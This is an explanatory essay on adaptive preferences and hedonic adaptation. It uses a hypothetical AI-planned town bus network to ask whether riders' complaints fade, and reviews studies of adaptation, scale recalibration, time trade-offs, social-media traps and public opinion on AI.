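A utilitarian who can only rank options is stuck here, as with the farm labourer. One who can add up satisfaction has to recommend the old life, since 10 is more than 8. Elster thinks that this is wrong, because even the smallest loss of welfare would then outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. The industrial workers are frustrated because they no longer limit their wants to what they can get, and he thinks that this release can be worth some unhappiness. (He accepts that the pursuit of goods can eventually turn into an addiction, but not that it had done so in the early stages of industrialisation.)

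However, frustration can also come from expecting too much. Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US military, that soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where their chances of it were better. They may have stopped resigning themselves to their rank, or they may have developed unrealistic hopes. A utilitarian might dismiss frustration that rests on irrational hopes. Elster admits that the two kinds of frustration are hard to tell apart, and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

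Elster's argument still supports a planner who goes ahead despite complaints that life was better before. But it doesn't cover the woman who wants route 12, because unlike Elster's industrial workers, she doesn't prefer her new life to the old one. It also wouldn't cover an AI whose changes left everyone content, because people who want nothing more may just have adapted again. Elster also separates whether industrialisation made people better off from whether it could have been less harsh, and a person can be glad of a change and still have a fair complaint about how it happened.

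### A model of people who lean towards what they have

Elster gives no general method for comparing two ways of life when each looks best to the people living it, but *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) proposes one. Von Weizsäcker compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Such a rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

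Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, hypothesizes that people lean towards what they already have. More exactly, if someone who is used to *x* prefers *y*, she will also prefer *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. He calls such preferences adaptive, using the word more broadly than Elster does, since the option a person doesn't prefer need not be out of reach. For example, if a teacher gives coffee mugs to 50 of 100 students at random, the owners will on average value a mug substantially more than the other students do.

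Von Weizsäcker's main result concerns series of changes in which people prefer each change to what they are used to at the time. If people lean towards what they have, and their preferences meet some further conditions, no such series can end where it began, a property he calls non-circularity. Under slightly different conditions the converse also holds, and there is then a fixed ranking that doesn't depend on what anyone is used to, in which *B* ranks above *A* exactly when such a series leads from *A* to *B*.

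His simplest proof assumes that satisfaction has a numerical score and that any state of affairs scores highest with people who are used to it. Suppose a town moves from bus network A to B and then to C:

- People used to A give it 50 and would give B 54, so they welcome B.
- Once they are used to B, they give it 60. They would give C 63, so they welcome C.
- Once they are used to C, they give it 70.

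Returning to A would count as an improvement only if people used to C scored it above 70. But A's highest score is 50, from people used to A, so a series of improvements can't lead the town back to it.

People who want things more once they lack them can welcome every step in a series of changes and still end up where they started. In von Weizsäcker's example, a man sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys it back for €700. Someone then gives him €200, so he has the same piano and the same money as before.

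Von Weizsäcker shows with a counterexample that the further conditions matter. Suppose people used to A like B best and C least, people used to B like C best and A least, and people used to C like A best and B least. In his sense, they all lean towards what they have, yet they would move from A to B to C and back to A. His theorem rules this out by assuming, among other things, that people choose between quantities of goods, that more is always better, and that preferences vary smoothly. A bus network is a package of gains and losses, so the AI can't assume his theorem applies.

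The model also contains an argument for overriding complaints. Von Weizsäcker praises "preference entrepreneurs" such as Steve Jobs, who introduce a product that most people would have rejected in advance, expecting them to like it once they have it. But nobody had to buy Jobs's products, while the town's riders can't choose to keep the old network. And if people lean towards what they have, their approval afterwards is weak evidence that the change was good, because the same leaning would raise their approval of a mediocre change too.

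People can also complain about something and still want to keep it. Von Weizsäcker says that the British, the Germans and the Swiss all grumble about how their countries pay for health care, but that large majorities in each country would vote against adopting either of the other two systems.

### A two-way test

If people lean towards what they have, opinions that go against that leaning are the most informative. The AI learns fairly little from riders who knew only the old network and preferred it. It learns much more from riders who have got used to the new network and still prefer the old one. Habit can't explain their preference, because habit now favours the new network. By von Weizsäcker's definition, people used to the old network would then prefer it too, so the old network is preferred whichever one people are used to.

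That reasoning assumes that the riders have lost their old habits, which may take years, and that being unable to have the old network isn't what makes them want it. So the AI should also ask people with no history in the town. It could let newcomers try both networks for a few months each, with half of them starting on the old one. The AI should therefore check both whether people still prefer the old state after living in the new one and whether people new to both states agree with them.

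| | Newcomers prefer the old network | Newcomers prefer the new network |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-standing riders still prefer the old** | Habit is an unlikely explanation, and the complaint stands. | The complaint probably reflects these riders' own histories, which may include real losses. |
| **Long-standing riders now prefer the new** | The riders may have got used to something worse. | The original complaint was probably a matter of adjustment. |

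The test can count against contentment as well as complaints. If the riders have grown content with the new network but newcomers prefer the old one, the AI has evidence that its change was a mistake, even though hardly anyone is still complaining.

Elster suggests something similar when he imagines a policy of experiments that would let people try alternatives without committing themselves. But he thinks people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have less substance as persons, even though they would make a better-informed choice between city and country. A few months on a different bus wouldn't affect anyone's character, but an experiment with work or schooling might.

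Newcomers are also poor judges of anything that takes years to appreciate. Someone who drew up timetables for a month would have little idea of what Ines lost, and after ten years they would no longer be a newcomer. Newcomers have no neighbours on the direct bus and didn't choose a flat because of it, so they can't report what its loss means to people with those ties. Their agreement may not be independent either. Von Weizsäcker counts imitation as a form of adaptation, and a newcomer who spends every morning at a bus stop with people who hate the new network may soon hate it too.

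Nor does the test deal with fairness. Long-standing riders and newcomers could all prefer a network that leaves the night-shift cleaners without a bus.

For the largest changes, a trial of the old conditions may be impossible. A town can bring back an old bus network for three months, but nobody could have let a Manchester mill worker in 1850 try the village life his grandparents knew. Once everyone who lived under the old conditions has died, the only people left to ask are those who grew up with the new ones.

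## Which changes do people get used to?

A town that surveys its bus riders again after a year assumes that a year is long enough to get used to a new network. Psychologists and economists have mostly measured how long people take to adjust to bigger events, such as marriage, bereavement and losing a job. Their estimates range from a year or two to never.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

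In the best-known study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The difference between the winners and the controls was not statistically significant, and the winners took less pleasure in ordinary events than the controls did. The accident victims' average was still above the midpoint of the scale, which surprised people.

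Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006) that the accident victims in the study were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls. That would put the average victim below roughly three quarters of the controls. The study is often remembered as showing that people get over practically anything, but its own figures don't support that.

Even if the groups had been equally happy, that wouldn't have shown adaptation, because nobody had measured their happiness before the win or the accident. Sociable, adventurous people may be both happier than average and more likely to break their backs. If so, the accident victims started out happier than the controls and lost more happiness than the comparison suggests. The victims did rate their past lives as happier than the controls rated theirs. Brickman and his co-authors took this to mean that the victims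 idealised the past, but a single interview can't show whether they did or whether they really had been happier.

### The treadmill

Brickman and Donald Campbell had already proposed the theory in 1971, before the study. They described a "hedonic treadmill", on which people react to good and bad events and soon drift back to neutral. They borrowed the idea from research on perception. For example, a medium-weight box feels light to someone who has been lifting heavy ones all day.

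Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, present a later version by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein. Let X be how good a person's circumstances are, L the level she is used to, and u how she feels. Then, for each period t:

Lₜ = aXₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)Lₜ₋₁

uₜ = c + f(Xₜ − Lₜ)

Here a is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1, and f rises with the gap between what a person has and what she is used to. Suppose a rider is used to a bus service worth 10, the town replaces it with one worth 6, and her a is 0.5. The gap is −4 in the first period, then −2, −1 and −0.5. As it shrinks toward zero, only c remains, the part of the feeling that doesn't depend on what she is used to. If waiting in the rain is unpleasant for anyone, however often they do it, c is negative and she never quite gets over the change.

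Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shift in what someone is used to from a loss of sensitivity. A rider whose level has dropped to 6 would be delighted to get the old service back, while one who has become numb to the difference would barely notice. Both may have stopped complaining, so the AI can't tell from their silence which of them would benefit from restoring the old routes.

In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen gave the name "set point" to the level of well-being that people return to. Using data on twins, they estimated that 80% of the stable part of well-being is heritable, and concluded that life circumstances hardly matter. If this were right, an AI could wait for almost any complaint to fade. But it would also have no reason to improve the buses, since riders would soon get used to the improvement.

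Diener and colleagues keep the idea that people adapt to many things, but revise the rest of the theory. Most people are fairly happy most of the time, so the level they return to is above neutral, and it varies with temperament. Each person has more than one level, because moods and satisfaction with life can move in opposite directions. These levels can also change permanently. Over 17 years in Germany, 24% of people ended up significantly above or below where they had started, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more. People also differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

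### Following the same people for years

The evidence for these revisions comes mainly from panel studies, which survey the same people every year and so record their answers before and after an event. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used over 130,000 yearly answers from working-age people in a German panel that ran from 1984 to 2003. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10.

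They compared each person with herself in other years, so the results can't simply reflect gloomy people being more likely to lose their jobs. They estimated the effect of an event separately for the first year after it, the second year and so on. The estimate for the fourth year should be similar to the one for the first if people don't adapt, and close to zero if they adapt completely.

The table gives their results for four events, and adds disability from a study by Richard Lucas that Diener and colleagues describe.

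| Event | Effect at first | Share that had faded | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.31 points for men, +0.39 for women | Practically all | By the third year | Clark and colleagues |
| Death of a spouse | −1.02 points for both | About 80% for men, 70% for women | By the second year | Clark and colleagues |
| Layoff, apart from its effects on income and employment | −0.25 points for men, −0.14 for women | All | By the third year for men, the second for women | Clark and colleagues |
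| Unemployment, while it lasts | −0.76 points for men, −0.53 for women | About a third for men; about 70% for women, on very few cases | After five years or more | Clark and colleagues |
| Complete disability | 1.20 standard deviations below the earlier level (average after onset) | Very little | Over an average of seven years | Diener and colleagues |

The size of the first shock is a poor guide to the total loss. Bereavement hits men harder than unemployment in the first year. But if one adds up the estimates for the first five years, widowers lose about 1.5 points' worth of satisfaction for a year, and men who stay unemployed lose about 3.6. (The later figures are rough, because few people in the panel stayed unemployed for that long.)

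The recovery times are less certain than the table suggests. Diener and colleagues, drawing on other work with the German panel, say that widows and widowers took about eight years to recover, and even then not fully. Clark and colleagues found that most of the effect had gone after two years. In the 2006 version of their paper, they called adaptation to marriage incomplete, but in the published article they reported that they couldn't reject complete adaptation. Failing to find a lasting effect doesn't prove that there isn't one, particularly for widowers, of whom the panel had only 123.

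How fully people seem to recover from a change depends on which survey counts as "before". Women's satisfaction had already dropped by about half a point in the year before their husbands died, presumably because many of the husbands were ill. Men were less satisfied than usual as early as four years before they became unemployed. An AI could overestimate its riders' recovery if its first survey came after their satisfaction had begun to fall. Suppose their satisfaction with the buses is 7.5, falls to 7 when the town announces the new network, falls to 6.5 when the network opens, and is back at 7 a year later. The recovery looks complete if the AI compares that last figure with a survey taken just before the opening, but riders have regained only half of the point they lost in total.

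*Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) showed adaptation more clearly, especially to bad events, by dating events to within 3 months rather than 12. A yearly survey may miss the worst of a shock or blur it with the recovery.

### Losing work

Unemployment is the exception in the German results. Clark and colleagues found little sign that men got used to it, and only some sign, after four years, that women did. It also seems to be the event on the list that an advanced AI is most likely to cause.

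The German figures are adjusted for household income, so lost wages don't explain the drop. The invented town replaced its timetable planners, Paul and Ines, and will pay them for life. Their salaries protect them from poverty, but the figures suggest that much of what hurts about losing a job isn't the lost income. Their situation may feel more like early retirement, because they don't have to apply for jobs they won't get or justify themselves to a benefits office. Still, the AI can't assume that they will get used to losing their jobs in a year or two, as newly-weds get used to marriage.

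Clark and colleagues also controlled for whether people had work, so their milder result for layoffs leaves out the harm of still being unemployed. Among people with the same income and employment status, the effect of having been dismissed fades within two or three years.

Finding new work helps a good deal, but Diener and colleagues note that some of the damage from unemployment seems to last. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that life satisfaction generally falls further with repeated spells of unemployment. By contrast, people were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first. If AI makes a series of occupations obsolete, workers who have already retrained twice may find the third job loss hardest.

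How people lose their jobs may also matter. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (Song, 2018) compared Americans who had lost a job involuntarily with those who hadn't. Men who had lost a job rated their lives 6.49 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.07 for men who hadn't. The difference appeared only among men who had been laid off, not among those whose whole plant had closed. One possible explanation is that a layoff, unlike a closure, suggests that the worker was less able. Women who had lost jobs rated their lives about as highly as other women did, but reported more pain and sadness during the day.

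The gap was smaller for people who had lost their jobs longer ago, which fits adaptation. But Song compared different people at one time, as Brickman did, so those who lost their jobs may have been less happy beforehand.

### Conditions that keep happening

The riders face bad bus service every morning, so studies of lasting conditions fit their situation better than studies of single events such as a wedding or a dismissal. Studies of lasting conditions are less encouraging about whether people adapt.

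Weinstein (1982), in *Community noise problems*, interviewed people who lived near a new highway about four months after it opened, and again a year later. They were just as annoyed the second time, and more pessimistic about ever getting used to the noise. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, similarly found little evidence in German data on almost 54,000 people that they adapted to being poor while they remained poor.

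The evidence on commuting is mixed. Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress that doesn't pay*, found that Germans with longer commutes were less satisfied with their lives, although one might expect cheaper housing or better pay to compensate. Dickerson, Hole and Munford (2014) found no such general relationship in British data. An AI that adds six minutes to someone's commute can't determine from these studies how long she will mind.

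Comparisons between countries are also hard to reconcile with complete adaptation. Diener and colleagues report that a nation's wealth and its human rights record both strongly predict how satisfied its people are. If people got used to any stable condition, those in poor or repressive countries should be about as satisfied as everyone else. Other differences between countries could explain part of the pattern.

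Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler theorize that a condition affects people for as long as it holds their attention, which could explain why people get over a death sooner than a noisy road. Traffic noise keeps interrupting them long after they would have stopped noticing a new kitchen. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert add that people keep thinking about things they can't explain. Diener and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet tested these theories rigorously. If these theories are right, a rider who knows why route 12 was cut will get over it sooner than one who doesn't. That would give the AI a practical reason to explain its decisions, in addition to the riders' right to an explanation.

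### Moods recover faster than judgements

How quickly people seem to adapt depends on what you ask them. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people, four family events and four work events. They found that most of the events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judged their lives than on how they felt day to day. They also could not predict an event's effect from how desirable people generally consider it.

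A rider may be as cheerful as ever by next winter and still say the old service was better. Before an AI tells her her displeasure will fade, it should decide whether it means her mood or her opinion.

Studies of whole countries show how much this choice can matter. Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, scored the sentiment of tweets from ten countries around the start of Covid lockdowns and around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Happiness by this measure fell, then returned to its earlier level within two to three weeks. Yet Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, cite a British survey in which life satisfaction dropped sharply in March 2020 and recovered only slowly. Their own analysis of several large surveys found that recent crises had modest effects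 on life satisfaction, but dissatisfaction with the economy and with democracy persisted for some time.

Tweets are a poor basis for discounting complaints. People don't tweet every day about things that still bother them, and none of the ten countries was the one Russia invaded. An AI that changes how a city is governed might see public sentiment recover within a month, even though residents' opinion of the new arrangement hasn't changed.

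Social comparison may make some losses last longer than others. In *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026) built a computer simulation in which people adapt to changes in income according to the formula above but also compare themselves with others. The comparisons often kept them from recovering fully. A loss that hit only a few people did them more lasting damage than one that hit many, because the few saw everyone else doing better. People with low incomes who had been happy before were especially likely not to recover.

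This is a simulation, so it shows what follows from its assumptions rather than how real people behave, and it doesn't overturn the panel studies. But it suggests a possibility the town could check. Since 60% of its riders gained from the new network, the other 40% may find their slower journeys harder to accept than if everyone's had got slower.

### Do people know how long they will mind?

Psychologists who study affective forecasting, or how people predict their own feelings, have repeatedly found that people expect to feel worse after a bad event, and for longer, than they do. An AI therefore can't rely on simply asking people whether they will get used to a change.

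A central experiment concerns university tenure, a permanent post that an academic either wins or is refused after some years. In *Immune neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after the decision, and asked former assistant professors who had already had their decision how happy they were. Those still waiting expected that success would leave them much happier than failure for the first five years. Among those who knew the outcome, people who had won tenure weren't reliably happier than people who hadn't. The researchers' explanation is that people overlook their own ability to make the best of things, for example by deciding that what they failed to get wasn't worth having.

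The forecasters and the people who had lived through the decision were different individuals, which weakens the comparison. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, raised a more general objection. Researchers often ask people how they will feel if something happens, and people answer with how they will feel about that event, but the researchers later ask how they feel in general. Someone who correctly predicted that she would be upset about losing an election can then look like a bad forecaster because she is enjoying her lunch. When both questions were about the event, people's predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the error also appears in studies where the questions match. The error is probably real, but the early studies likely exaggerated it.

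Either way, the finding is a reason to be sceptical only of predictions, such as a rider's claim before the change that she will be miserable for years. A rider who says a year afterwards that she is still annoyed is reporting how she feels now, so the finding gives no reason to doubt her.

Outsiders make forecasting errors too. Diener and colleagues point out that when people in bad circumstances turn out to be happier than others expected, this mainly shows that the others were wrong. For example, the scores of Brickman's accident victims surprised people who had never been paralysed, but their surprise is not evidence that the victims had recovered.

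### Which complaints should fade, and whose?

This evidence tentatively suggests that complaints about the switch to the new bus network should mostly fade, such as irritation at learning a new timetable or boarding the wrong bus in the first week. Some of the sadness about route 12 should fade too, if the riders who miss it find other ways to see their neighbours. Complaints about a recurring problem are less likely to fade, especially if the problem varies from day to day, like a bus that may or may not have room. The AI should expect the least adaptation where someone has lost her work, her income or the ability to get around because of the change. These predictions mostly extrapolate from much larger events, so the town would still need to check them against its own riders.

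Even a good prediction of this kind describes only a group's average. Lucas, Clark and colleagues, in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years and found that those who married returned, on average, to about their earlier level of satisfaction. But many were still happier or less happy than before years later, and these differences cancelled out in the average. The changes varied between people almost as much as their initial satisfaction did.

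An average can show complete adaptation when nobody has adapted. If five people end up a point happier with their lives and five end up a point less happy, the average returns to its original level.

Differences in how fast people adjust cause a similar problem. If two riders lose the same amount, but one has an a of 0.5 in the formula above and the other has an a of 0.05, then after four rounds of adjustment the first has 6% of the original gap left and the second has 81%. The average, about 44%, is far off for both riders.

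The AI might try to predict who will recover quickly. Diener and colleagues list some candidates, including optimism, social support and a habit of looking at setbacks in a different light. But personality is a better guide to how happy people are than to how they will change. Chilver, Champaigne-Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors, personality, health behaviours, cognition, and life events*, studied 1,017 healthy adults. Neuroticism was among the strongest predictors of how well people were doing at the start, but not of how they changed over the following year, when events at work and traumatic events mattered more. (Extraversion and conscientiousness helped to predict both.)

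Using such predictions to weigh complaints is also somewhat unfair, because the town would give the least weight to the riders who cope best, although they lost the same bus as everyone else. If a rider still minds after two years, her own answer is better evidence about her than any curve fitted to other people's data.

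## Do silence and continued use show that a change was good?

Suppose two years after the switch, the rider who missed route 12 has stopped complaining. She rates the new network 8 out of 10, as she once rated the old one, and she takes it to work every day. The AI could easily conclude that she got used to the change and lost nothing.

A user whose satisfaction score falls after a change and then recovers may have adapted, but the score can follow the same pattern while the loss remains. She may now mean something different by an 8. She may be working hard to make the new service bearable. Or the loss may still matter to her without affecting her mood.

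### The same score for a worse journey

People have to decide for themselves what the numbers on a satisfaction scale stand for, and they can change their minds without noticing. Psychologists call this scale recalibration. Suppose the rider gives 10 to the quickest trip to work she can remember and 0 to the slowest, and spaces everything else evenly between them. On the old network her quickest trip took 20 minutes and her slowest took 60. Her usual trip took 28, so she scored it

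10 × (60 − 28) / (60 − 20) = 8.

On the new network her usual trip takes 40 minutes. At first she still judges it by the old extremes and gives it a 5. Two years later she compares it only with other trips on the new network, which range from 32 minutes to 72. Her usual trip now scores

10 × (72 − 40) / (72 − 32) = 8.

The survey shows a full recovery, although her journey is still 12 minutes longer. In hedonic adaptation her feelings would have improved, but here she may feel exactly as she did when she answered 5. The AI could check by asking her to score the old 28-minute trip again by her present standards, but she would have to give it 11 and the scale stops at 10.

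Health researchers do something similar when they ask patients to rate an earlier period a second time. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women first rated their ability to carry out work and everyday activities at 72 out of 100, but later rated the same period at 41. In retrospect, they also rated themselves worse on six of the other nine dimensions, including pain and fatigue. Yet their ratings of overall quality of life hardly changed, from 53 at the time to 56 in retrospect.

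Either a change of standards or a faulty memory could explain these gaps, and the scores alone can't separate the two. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* has the same difficulty. It followed 44 people with spinal cord injuries through three interviews. Between the second and the third, their ratings of their own health slipped by 0.02, but at the third they recalled an improvement of 0.06. (Both changes were small enough to be chance.)

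In both studies, people later gave the earlier period a lower score than they had at the time. If their standards had changed, a before-and-after comparison would hide some improvement. So the AI can't assume that recalibration always makes the new bus network look better than it is, because it could also make a better service look no better than the old one.

### Coping, and losses that mood misses

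A rider can also honestly give the service an 8, by the same standards as before, because she has found ways to manage. She leaves home a quarter of an hour earlier, a neighbour walks her son to school, and she carries a folding stool for the stop with no bench. Her score reflects how well these arrangements work, but not the extra time and effort they take. If the neighbour moves away, her satisfaction may drop sharply even if the buses haven't changed.

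If the AI treated her score as praise for the network, it would be taking credit for her effort. It could ask what her journey now takes in time, money and favours, and whether she could keep it up through an illness or a second job.

Other losses don't show up in mood. Ines, who used to draw up the bus timetables, may be cheerful at home and still lack the work she cared about. Residents who once had a say over the bus routes may feel no different from day to day now that an AI decides. Whether they are worse off depends partly on which theory of well-being is right.

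### How much life would people give up?

Health economists use the time trade-off to ask about a loss without relying on mood or a ten-point scale. They ask a patient to choose between, say, ten years with her condition and a shorter time in full health. If she thinks 8.3 healthy years would be as good as ten years with the condition, the condition's "utility" is 0.83. A lower number means she would give up more life to be rid of it.

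Because the answer is in years, it can't recover merely because she has changed what she means by an 8. It also lets her count anything she cares about, including the effort of coping and activities she has learned to live without. (It isn't perfect, since her idea of full health may shift too.)

*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* used this method with people who have Crohn's, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Patients valued their current health at 0.83 on average, meaning they would give up about 17% of their time for full health. But 103 of the 201 who answered wouldn't give up any. The others would have traded about 35% on average, a substantial loss that is partly hidden in the overall average. Those who refused to trade may have had little to complain about, or may have been unwilling to shorten their lives for some other reason,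 such as having young children.

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, the psychologist Dylan Smith and his colleagues surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 patients who had had a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed the colostomy in 100 of these patients. The researchers asked people about their current quality of life and used a time trade-off to measure how they valued life with a colostomy.

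The same person can answer the two questions very differently. Someone may say that her life is going well and still be willing to give up years of it to be rid of the bag. Her answers are consistent, because the first is about her life as a whole and the second is about what she has lost to the condition. An AI that collected only the first answer would see no loss.

Former patients rated the utility of life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Inexperience can't explain the difference, because the former patients had lived with one. Current patients may play down a burden they can't escape, or former patients may remember it as worse than it was, as the paper's title suggests. The groups may also have differed from the start, since not every colostomy is reversible.

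The closest equivalent in the invented town would be people who used the new network for a year and then bought a car or moved somewhere with a direct bus. They no longer have to learn to accept it. If they rate it far lower than the riders who still depend on it do, the AI should at least suspect that some of those riders are content because they have no alternative.

### Outsiders misjudge losses too

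This reasoning can go badly wrong when outsiders use it to explain away other people's satisfaction. Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than non-disabled people expect. Disability scholars such as Elizabeth Barnes argue that this may be because outsiders overrate the loss, not because something is distorting disabled people's answers. An outsider who imagines using a wheelchair may think mainly about what she would give up, and hardly at all about an ordinary day five years later.

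A disabled person's willingness to give up years of life for a cure doesn't settle the matter either. She may want the cure partly to escape stairs, being stared at and unhelpful employers. Building a ramp would then reduce the loss without changing her body.

The Crohn's study gives this reply some support, but only for severe illness. The public valued life with severe disease at 0.65, while patients valued it at 0.73. When the disease also involved painful abnormal passages called fistulas, the public's value was 0.59 and the patients' was 0.69. For mild disease, with or without fistulas, the two groups hardly differed. We can't tell from these numbers which group was right about severe disease, because patients' higher values could reflect either better knowledge or adaptation.

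Outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that people with pain rated it as worse than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that outsiders underestimate conditions with no clear outward sign.

Even professional experience only partly helps people judge which problems matter most to patients. *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems* asked 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students which problems most affect patients' quality of life. Almost 80% chose how often the bag needs changing, which wasn't among the seven problems in a score built from patients' own answers. When the professionals ranked how much different answers mattered, about half matched the patients' ranking poorly.

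An AI that plans buses is an outsider of this kind. It can measure how much longer a trip takes and may give that too much weight, while missing the anxiety of a rider who never knows whether there will be room for her wheelchair. It therefore needs evidence before it decides that a contented rider is hiding a loss or that an unhappy rider has lost nothing. But Barnes's argument relies on what disabled people say about their own lives, so the AI can't use it to infer that silent riders are content when it hasn't asked them.

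### Using something and wishing nobody had it

If the rider takes the new bus every day, that shows she prefers it to walking, but not that she prefers it to the old one. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose rather than from what they say in surveys. But the rider can't choose between the old bus and the new one, because the town has only one bus network.

Use can mislead even when people are free to stop. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked the students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks, using a method that rewards honest answers with real money. They varied what other students would be doing in the meantime:

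| Situation | TikTok, average user | Instagram, average user |
|---|---|---|
| I quit and nobody else does | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| I quit when other participants at my university have been asked to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at my university quit, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok and Instagram make their users much better off by the usual standard, yet many of those users would prefer that the products did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They found that 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted to be paid to quit alone, but 60% of the same TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid to have everyone quit together.

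Their model shows how this can be rational. Let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using a free app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what she gets from staying off it. They set her position in a world where nobody has the app at zero. Then

value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existing at all = u(1, X).

If the first value is $55 and the second is −$24, then u(0, X) must be −$79. With TikTok around, the average student is $24 worse off than if nobody had it, but she would be $79 worse off if she were the only one to quit. So she keeps using it. (This treats the experiment's university-wide shutdown as a world without the app, which it only approximates.)

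Students who would rather the app didn't exist most often mentioned a fear of missing out when explaining why they still used it. People who stay off the app can be worse off too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a later summary, *Product market traps in social media*, that the average payment to shut TikTok down on campus rose from $24 to $43 once they included the minority of students who didn't use it.

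The researchers considered whether students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. They repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, where a non-user has less reason to feel left out. Students put a large positive value on those apps existing, so the method doesn't make every app look like a trap.

The sample is a bigger worry, because people willing to quit for a month may like social media less than others do. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, chose to join the deactivation study. Participants also put the chance that the collective Instagram shutdown would happen at only about 45%, but this seems less of a problem because those who thought it more likely were even more in favor of it. The experiments therefore show that such traps exist and that many students were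 in one, but not how common they are among users in general.

Suppose the AI gives bus riders an app to plan their trips. As more people use it, the town takes down the printed timetables and closes the ticket office. Within a year 95% of riders use the app, but this is very weak evidence that they wanted the change, because even riders who liked the timetables and the ticket office had to switch once those were gone.

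The app could gain users without improving. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who go without its product, and suggest that the green bubbles marking messages from Android phones on iPhones may work this way. If the AI judges its app by how many people use it, the AI will count taking down the last printed timetable as a success.

### More people use AI, and no fewer worry about it

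AI itself offers a test on a much larger scale. In an earlier report, the polling company Gallup noted that Americans with more experience of AI viewed it more favourably, and suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow." Usage has since expanded a good deal. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The trend in feelings about AI comes from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the figures on use come from *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026).

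| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT | Use any AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% | 33% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% | – |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% | 49% |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed roughly level while the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled. If use reliably brought acceptance, concern should have fallen. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, even though younger adults use chatbots more than older adults do.

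Some of the comparisons are imperfect because Pew changed its wording. Before 2026, it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which if anything should have counted more people as users. Its 2021 question about feelings was also worded differently, as Max Roser notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Roser compared five American surveys and found that offering a middle answer considerably reduces the share of positive answers, but that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

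Americans are unusual in this. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), Gallup's account of its survey with Microsoft, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries worry a lot. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

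Many people also use AI regularly while worrying about it. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 74% of people in the United States said AI worried them, as did 68% of those who used it every day. Worldwide, optimism and anxiety have risen at the same time. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* found that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products grew from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products make them nervous rose to 52%.

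### What the AI surveys leave open

Daily users might worry slightly less because trying AI eased their concerns, but it might just as well be that less worried people are more willing to try it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, told Matthew Gault for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) that causality was the biggest unanswered question.

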